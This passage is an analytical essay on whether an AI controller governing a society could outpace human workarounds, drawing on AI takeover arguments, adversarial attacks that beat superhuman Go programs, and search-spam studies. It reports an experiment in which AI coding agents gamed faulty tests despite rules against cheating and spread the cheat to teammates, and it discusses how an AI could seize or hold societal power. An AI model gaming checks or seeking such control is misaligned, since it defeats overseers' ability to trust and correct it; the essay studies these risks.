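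Most writers on this subject have asked whether an AI could take power from humanity, which is a slightly different question. A controller that already governs a society starts from a much stronger position, so some of their arguments support the opposite side when applied here.

### Many searchers against one

A society can search for workarounds in many places at once. Suppose a million groups each have a one-in-a-million chance per year of finding one that the controller can't tolerate. The chance that at least one group succeeds in a given year is about 63%. If the controller stops 99% of the successful groups in time, the chance that one gets through falls to about 1% a year, but that is still about 39% over fifty years.

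This assumes that the groups search independently. If they all ask the same AI model, they will tend to get the same answers, and a million groups may amount to only a few thousand separate searches. The controller can also ask that model first. People do better when they use what only they know, such as how their own factory works, because the controller has no sure way to get that information out of them, however intelligent it is.

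Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, looks for gaps in the argument that superhuman AI threatens humanity's existence. One gap is the assumption that human power comes from individual intelligence. A Stone Age genius might have struggled all day to fetch a pot of water, while an average American today can order drinks from other continents, because people have built up knowledge and institutions together. The Manhattan Project took a hundred thousand people several years, even with the brilliant mathematician John von Neumann among them. Grace adds that AI should be compared with people who have AI tools of their own, and that some tasks leave little room for improvement. For example, nobody can beat a careful player at noughts and crosses.

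Grace's argument weakens as the controller gets bigger. A single AI somewhat smarter than von Neumann would be one worker, but a controller could run as many copies of itself as the Manhattan Project had staff. Every copy could read what society has written down. Grace concedes that AI systems with the combined ability of a million human civilisations would probably win.

Erik Hoel, a neuroscientist and writer, thinks starting resources matter more than intelligence. In *Superintelligence faces a no-win scenario*, published in The Intrinsic Perspective, he argues that even a weak human chess player would beat a superintelligence that had only its king and pawns. In StarCraft, a computer game in which players gather resources and build armies, he thinks a 30-second head start would probably be enough for a great human player to win. He compares humanity to a StarCraft player whose bases already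 cover the map, and concludes that no lone agent could conquer it.

A July 2026 match in Go, a board game about surrounding territory, supports the point about head starts. Shin Jin-seo, the top-ranked human player, lost the first of three games to KataGo, a program that plays far better than any human, but came back to win the match. 천 (2026), in *'인류 대표' 신진서, 2점으로 AI 뛰어넘었다…혈투 끝에 4집반승*, reports that Shin won the second game by 4.5 points with a two-stone handicap, meaning two extra stones on the board at the start. It was the first time a professional had beaten KataGo in an official game. Shin won the last game by 11.5 points, according to 강 (2026), in *'알파고 충격 10년' AI 넘어선 '신'의 한수…신진서, 카타고에 역전승*.

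Hoel gives a good reason to doubt that an AI starting with nothing could seize control. But the same reasoning suggests that if people handed an AI control of the police, the banks and the data centres, it would be hard to dislodge because it would already hold the dominant position.

Hoel also asks how a superintelligence could conquer the world if it can't predict next week's weather. One reader replied that a plan might work whatever the weather. A thermostat keeps a room warm without a forecast, and a government can build flood walls without knowing when it will rain. In Ashby's terms, buffering can partly make up for a lack of foresight.

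Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman (2022) make a related argument in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over by playing "3-dimensional chess"*. They expect AI to have its greatest advantage in short tasks with clear feedback. Over longer periods, chance and missing information matter more, so extra thinking helps less. People who use AI for the short tasks might therefore keep up with an AI that makes long-term plans. This argument is more convincing about grand strategy than about regulation, because much of regulation consists of short tasks with clear feedback, such as spotting and closing a workaround, which don't require a long-term plan.

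In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that AI will do much better than trained people at forecasting political events or persuading people to act against their own interests. If they are right, new workarounds would surprise the controller about as often as they would surprise a good team of analysts, though the controller could still react much faster. They also distinguish between an AI's capability and its power, and want societies to limit the power, which is a reason not to create such a controller but doesn't help a society that already has one.

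### Speed, copies and foresight

Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) makes the classic case for the controller. An AI that gets far enough ahead could gain what Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage, enough to dominate the world completely. One possible source is speed. A mind that ran 10,000 times faster than a human's would do about 27 years of thinking in a day. It could study a new product overnight more thoroughly than a human agency could in a decade.

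Even a controller that thinks faster than people has to wait for them to react before it can tell whether a rule works, as the AI tax planner did in Karten and colleagues' simulation. Speed helps most when the controller has the facts and can act immediately, for instance by blocking a payment.

Holden Karnofsky (2022), in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, argues that AI wouldn't need to be smarter than people to defeat them, because it could outnumber them. He estimated that whoever trained the first human-level AI could use the same computers to run several hundred million copies of it for a year. With 300 million copies, a controller would have one for every 27 people on Earth. East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, had about one full-time employee for every 180 people.

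Such a controller could watch almost everyone, at least where it had cameras and records. But copies of one model share blind spots, so a trick that fools one copy may fool all 300 million. This is less likely with human inspectors, because they don't all miss the same things.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares compare the contest to a game against Stockfish, a chess program far stronger than any human. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they point out that a spectator can predict that Stockfish will win without being able to predict its moves. They expect superintelligence to have the greatest advantage in fields people understand poorly, where it could do things people didn't know were possible.

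The comparison is persuasive for a single contest under fixed rules. But regulated people and firms can invent new moves, and the controller has to play millions of contests at once. It doesn't need to win them all, but there may be some it must not lose.

A superhuman controller could also prepare for whole classes of response. Where a human agency bans one molecule after another, the controller might work out in advance which other molecules would have the same effect and write one rule that covers them all. This would close workarounds faster and lower the replacement rate.

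People who want to resist the controller may also have to coordinate without alerting it. If a plan needs 20 people and each has a 5% chance of giving it away, it stays secret 36% of the time. With 100 people, it stays secret less than 1% of the time. This protects the controller well against a coup, but less well against workarounds, which people seldom need to coordinate, as when drivers in Mexico City bought second cars.

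The controller could go further and remove people's freedom to adapt by deciding what they may buy, build and say. That might keep the chosen outcomes within bounds, but it would destroy much of what makes a society valuable.

### Superhuman Go programs and their attackers

Yudkowsky and Soares's comparison assumes that a program far stronger than humans will reliably win, at least under fixed rules. Researchers have tested this in Go by training programs solely to find a stronger program's weaknesses.

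In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an attacker against KataGo with less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. The attacker won more than 97% of its games, even when KataGo searched deeply enough to be stronger than any human. It lost to amateurs, but it beat KataGo by luring it into forming a large ring of stones and then capturing the whole ring. Human experts learned to do the same without a computer's help.

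The attackers first found a cruder trick that led KataGo to end the game too early by passing. Wang and colleagues closed that loophole with a rule about when KataGo could pass. They then ran the same training method again, and it produced the ring attack, so Kane's cycle of rule and response can evidently occur in Go.

*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three ways to fix the weakness. The first was to train KataGo on positions from the ring attack, which its developer had already begun doing. For the second, Tseng and colleagues put a version of KataGo through nine rounds in which an attacker looked for weaknesses and KataGo trained against it. For the third, they built a Go program with a different kind of neural network. They trained new attackers against all three. The table also includes a figure for deeper search from *Beyond the Board*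 (2024), a summary by the research group FAR.AI.

| Defence | New attacker | Search steps per move by the defender | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Original ring attack | 4,096 | 97% |
| None | Original ring attack | 10 million | 72% |
| Training on known attacks, to December 2023 | New ring attack | 4,096 | 65% |
| Training on known attacks, to December 2023 | New ring attack | 65,536 | 27% |
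| Training on known attacks, to December 2023 | "Gift" attack | 512 | 91% |
| Training on known attacks, to May 2024 | Larger ring attack | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Attacker from the last round | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Separately trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Separately trained attacker | 4,096 | 4% |
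| Different kind of neural network | Adapted ring attack | 65,536 | 78% |

In the gift attack, KataGo needlessly gives away two stones and can't recapture because the rules forbid repeating an earlier position. The other successful attacks were mostly variations on the ring attack. A person who has seen one ring attack can easily avoid the rest, but KataGo had to learn a defense against almost every variation separately and did not learn what they had in common.

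The defences still helped. After nine rounds, KataGo lost only a few percent of its games to the attackers it had already trained against. The separately trained attacker won 81% of games when KataGo's search was shallow, but only 4% when KataGo searched eight times as deeply. During the nine rounds, finding new attacks took 18 times as much computing power as learning to resist them. Tseng and colleagues think that a program might become fully secure if it trained against enough different attacks, but that attackers currently have the advantage.

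Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, report a more promising design. Their network combines two kinds of processing to take in the whole board, and it cut the measured success of the ring attack from 70% to 24%. But they measured this on 24 existing games. They didn't train a new attacker against the network, and KataGo had also looked much safer until someone trained one against it.

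These results are good news for society in one respect, because they show that a much weaker player can beat a superhuman one by searching for a weakness. Greater average ability doesn't automatically remove such weaknesses. Wang and colleagues' attack also worked on other superhuman Go programs without further training, so replacing the controller with a similar one might not remove the weakness.

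However, the attackers could query KataGo's neural network as often as they liked, and the network stayed the same while they practised. People facing a real controller might get only one attempt, after which the controller would study what they had done. Known attacks are easy to defend against, so a controller that kept learning could make many discoveries useless soon after they first succeeded. A general AI system might also read a paper about its own weakness and work out what went wrong, which KataGo can't do.

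### Google and search spam

Opponents can practise against a controller even if it keeps its workings secret. Google has never published its full ranking system, but anyone can put up a web page and see where it appears in the results. Honest businesses do this, and so do spammers, who want worthless pages to rank highly.

*Is Google Getting Worse?* (Bevendorff, Wiegmann and colleagues, 2024) tracked the results of 7,392 searches for product reviews over a year. Google's updates noticeably reduced spam, but the effects were mostly short-lived. Even so, Google's results contained somewhat less affiliate spam, which sites publish to earn commission on sales, at the end of the year than at the start. The quality of the writing had declined, however, and the other search engines in the study had similar problems.

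Google has since targeted broader kinds of conduct. In March 2024 it banned mass-producing pages to manipulate rankings, whether people or machines wrote them, and publishing outsiders' content on a trusted site to exploit the site's reputation. In April it said the changes had reduced low-quality, unoriginal content in its results by 45%. That figure is Google's own and doesn't show how long the improvement lasted. Some publishers who lost traffic complained to the European Commission, which in November 2025 began investigating whether Google was demoting news publishers unfairly. Regulated agents who can't get around a rule may still be able to appeal to someone with power over the regulator. A single controller of a whole society would have no authority above it unless people had kept one.

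Google may not be losing if the test is whether it keeps outcomes within bounds. Spam keeps coming back, but most people still find search results useful enough to go on searching. Google also has weaker tools than a government. It can demote a spammer's site but can't put the spammer in prison, and a new site costs very little. Its advertising income also gives it aims besides clean results. The study is therefore better evidence that adaptation can continue indefinitely than that it would overwhelm a controller with more power and a single aim.

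### Does society have comparable AI?

If a controller ran the best AI models itself, it could cut off everyone else's access to them. It would have more trouble taking back open-weight models, which people can download and run on their own computers. The gap between open-weight models and the best closed models therefore gives a rough idea of how far society would be behind the controller.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compared open-weight and closed models on a common index. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model was China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scored 337. A closed model had reached that level 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Other estimates are similar. Epoch AI puts the average gap since January 2026 at four months, and Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts it at about 4.4 months.

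The gap may be wider for the abilities that matter most here. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, finds a lag of more than half a year in cybersecurity. Finding software flaws is more like finding loopholes than most tasks in the general indexes are. Raschka also notes that the labs may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. If so, a controller with access to those models would have a longer lead than public comparisons show.

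The value of the lead depends on how fast the controller can change its rules. Suppose its AI finds every loophole 93 days before society's does. If the controller closes each one within 93 days, people who run their own search will find nothing left to use. If it takes a year, they can use each loophole for about nine months. Today's legislatures would waste most of a three-month lead, even if they searched every day with the best models.

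If AI progress speeds up, a model that is three months behind could be much further behind in ability than it would be today. People would also need chips to run the models they download, and a controller might own most of the chips.

According to Mozilla, Washington debated a ban on open weights in 2026 and decided against it. A ban could stop new releases without recalling old ones, so society's AI would stay roughly where it was while the controller's improved. The controller's lead, measured in time, would then grow by a day every day. But the leading open-weight model comes from China, so an American ban alone wouldn't have this effect.

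### Can a controller made of many agents govern itself?

A controller with hundreds of millions of copies also has to regulate the copies. Bostrom suggested that an AI might avoid some of the trouble human organisations have with their staff, because its parts wouldn't need aims of their own. If every copy had the same goal, none would have a reason to take bribes or hide mistakes.

An experiment suggests that even identical copies of an AI model can stop following the rules. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems that included a faulty test, which correct code would fail. An agent could pass only by cheating, for example by writing code that recognised the test and returned the wrong answer it required. The instructions forbade cheating and told agents to report a task they couldn't complete. About 80% of the 20,111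 agents used the same model, gpt-5.6-luna.

Among this model's agents, 7% cheated when working alone, and 94% cheated when they could see that a teammate had cheated and passed the automatic check. All the agents had the same rule against cheating, so copies that start with identical aims may still behave differently as they gain experience.

In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents who then saw a cheat in the team's record cheated as well. The rejected entries still showed them working code. A controller that shared its enforcement records with all its agents could have the same problem, because people can learn how to look for new workarounds from a list of closed ones.

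Vaid also planted a single cheater in networks of 256 agents, each of whom could see the work of six neighbours. Cheating among the other agents reached 11% in the next round and 30% three rounds later. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

Warnings reduced cheating, especially when they came early. When an honest agent pointed out the faulty test and the rule before the system had accepted a cheat, 20% of agents cheated, compared with 82% when the same warning came after acceptance. In another experiment, one cheater led 61 of 80 agents to cheat when nobody objected, 12 when one teammate objected and 2 when two objected. Adding a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance cut copying from 96% to 68%. So a controller would benefit from letting its agents challenge one another before it approves their work.

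The experiment made cheating unusually tempting because honest work could never pass the test. When the networks moved on to a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule. Agents that continued to a new problem in the same conversation did tend to cheat again, but this tendency largely disappeared when a fresh agent took over with only written notes. A controller could restart its agents often, but they would lose some of what they had learned.

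One model, Claude Opus 5.5, never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. A controller made up entirely of such agents might have only a small internal problem. But Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats much more often than a rival did, so good behaviour in one setting may not carry over to another. The controller would need to keep testing its own agents, just as a tax authority needs to audit people who have always paid.

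### Which conditions favour each side?

The earlier model of replacement rates can combine most of these conditions. The backlog in that model is a/((1 − b)c), and the controller wins if it can tolerate a backlog of that size. The figures below are invented. They assume that giving society strong AI raises the number of independent discoveries (a) from 10 a month to 100, and that broad rules cut the replacement rate (b) from 0.6 to 0.3.

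| Who has strong AI | Rules | Closing rate (c) | Open workarounds | Winner if the controller tolerates 30 | Winner if it tolerates 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controller only | Broad | 5 | 2.9 | Controller | Controller |
| Controller only | Narrow | 5 | 5 | Controller | Society |
| Controller only | Narrow | 0.5 | 50 | Society | Society |
| Both | Broad | 5 | 29 | Controller | Society |
| Both | Narrow | 5 | 50 | Society | Society |
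| Both | Broad | 0.5 | 286 | Society | Society |

With these numbers, the controller can let society have strong AI and still keep up only if it acts fast, writes broad rules and tolerates a fair amount of leakage. A controller that is slow to change its rules falls behind even if it has the only strong AI. Narrow patches like the ones in SocioHack would make keeping up harder even for a fast controller. As before, if the replacement rate is 1 or more, the backlog grows however fast the controller acts.

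Society's lag in AI would mean that people find fewer loopholes, because the controller could close some first. In the model, this moves a society with strong AI back towards the first three rows. A fast controller would benefit most, since a slow one would close few loopholes during the lag.

The model leaves out how quickly a workaround spreads. Suppose one starts with 10 users and the number doubles every week. A controller that closes it after four weeks faces 160 users, while one that takes twelve weeks faces about 41,000. Where people copy quickly, a controller gains more from noticing a workaround a few weeks earlier than from predicting it a year in advance. It has time to work out a response if copying is slow or expensive.

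A fast controller with better AI would therefore probably keep something like tax revenue within bounds, even if society never stopped adapting. Most tax schemes do limited damage before the controller closes them, and it can recover some of the money later. The controller is in a much weaker position when even one successful evasion is intolerable, because neither speed nor a low replacement rate is enough to prevent every one.

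For dangers of that kind, reducing the number of searchers may help more. In the earlier example, a million groups each had a one-in-a-million chance of success, and a controller that stopped 99% of the successful ones still faced a 1% risk each year. Suppose instead that the work requires rare materials, and the controller lets only 100 laboratories have them. With the same odds for each laboratory, the risk is 0.01% a year even if the controller never catches anyone. Real laboratories would have better odds than the average group, but their odds would have to be a hundred times higher for the risk to reach 1%. Restricting the materials works only while they stay rare, and a society with strong AI might find a way to do without them.
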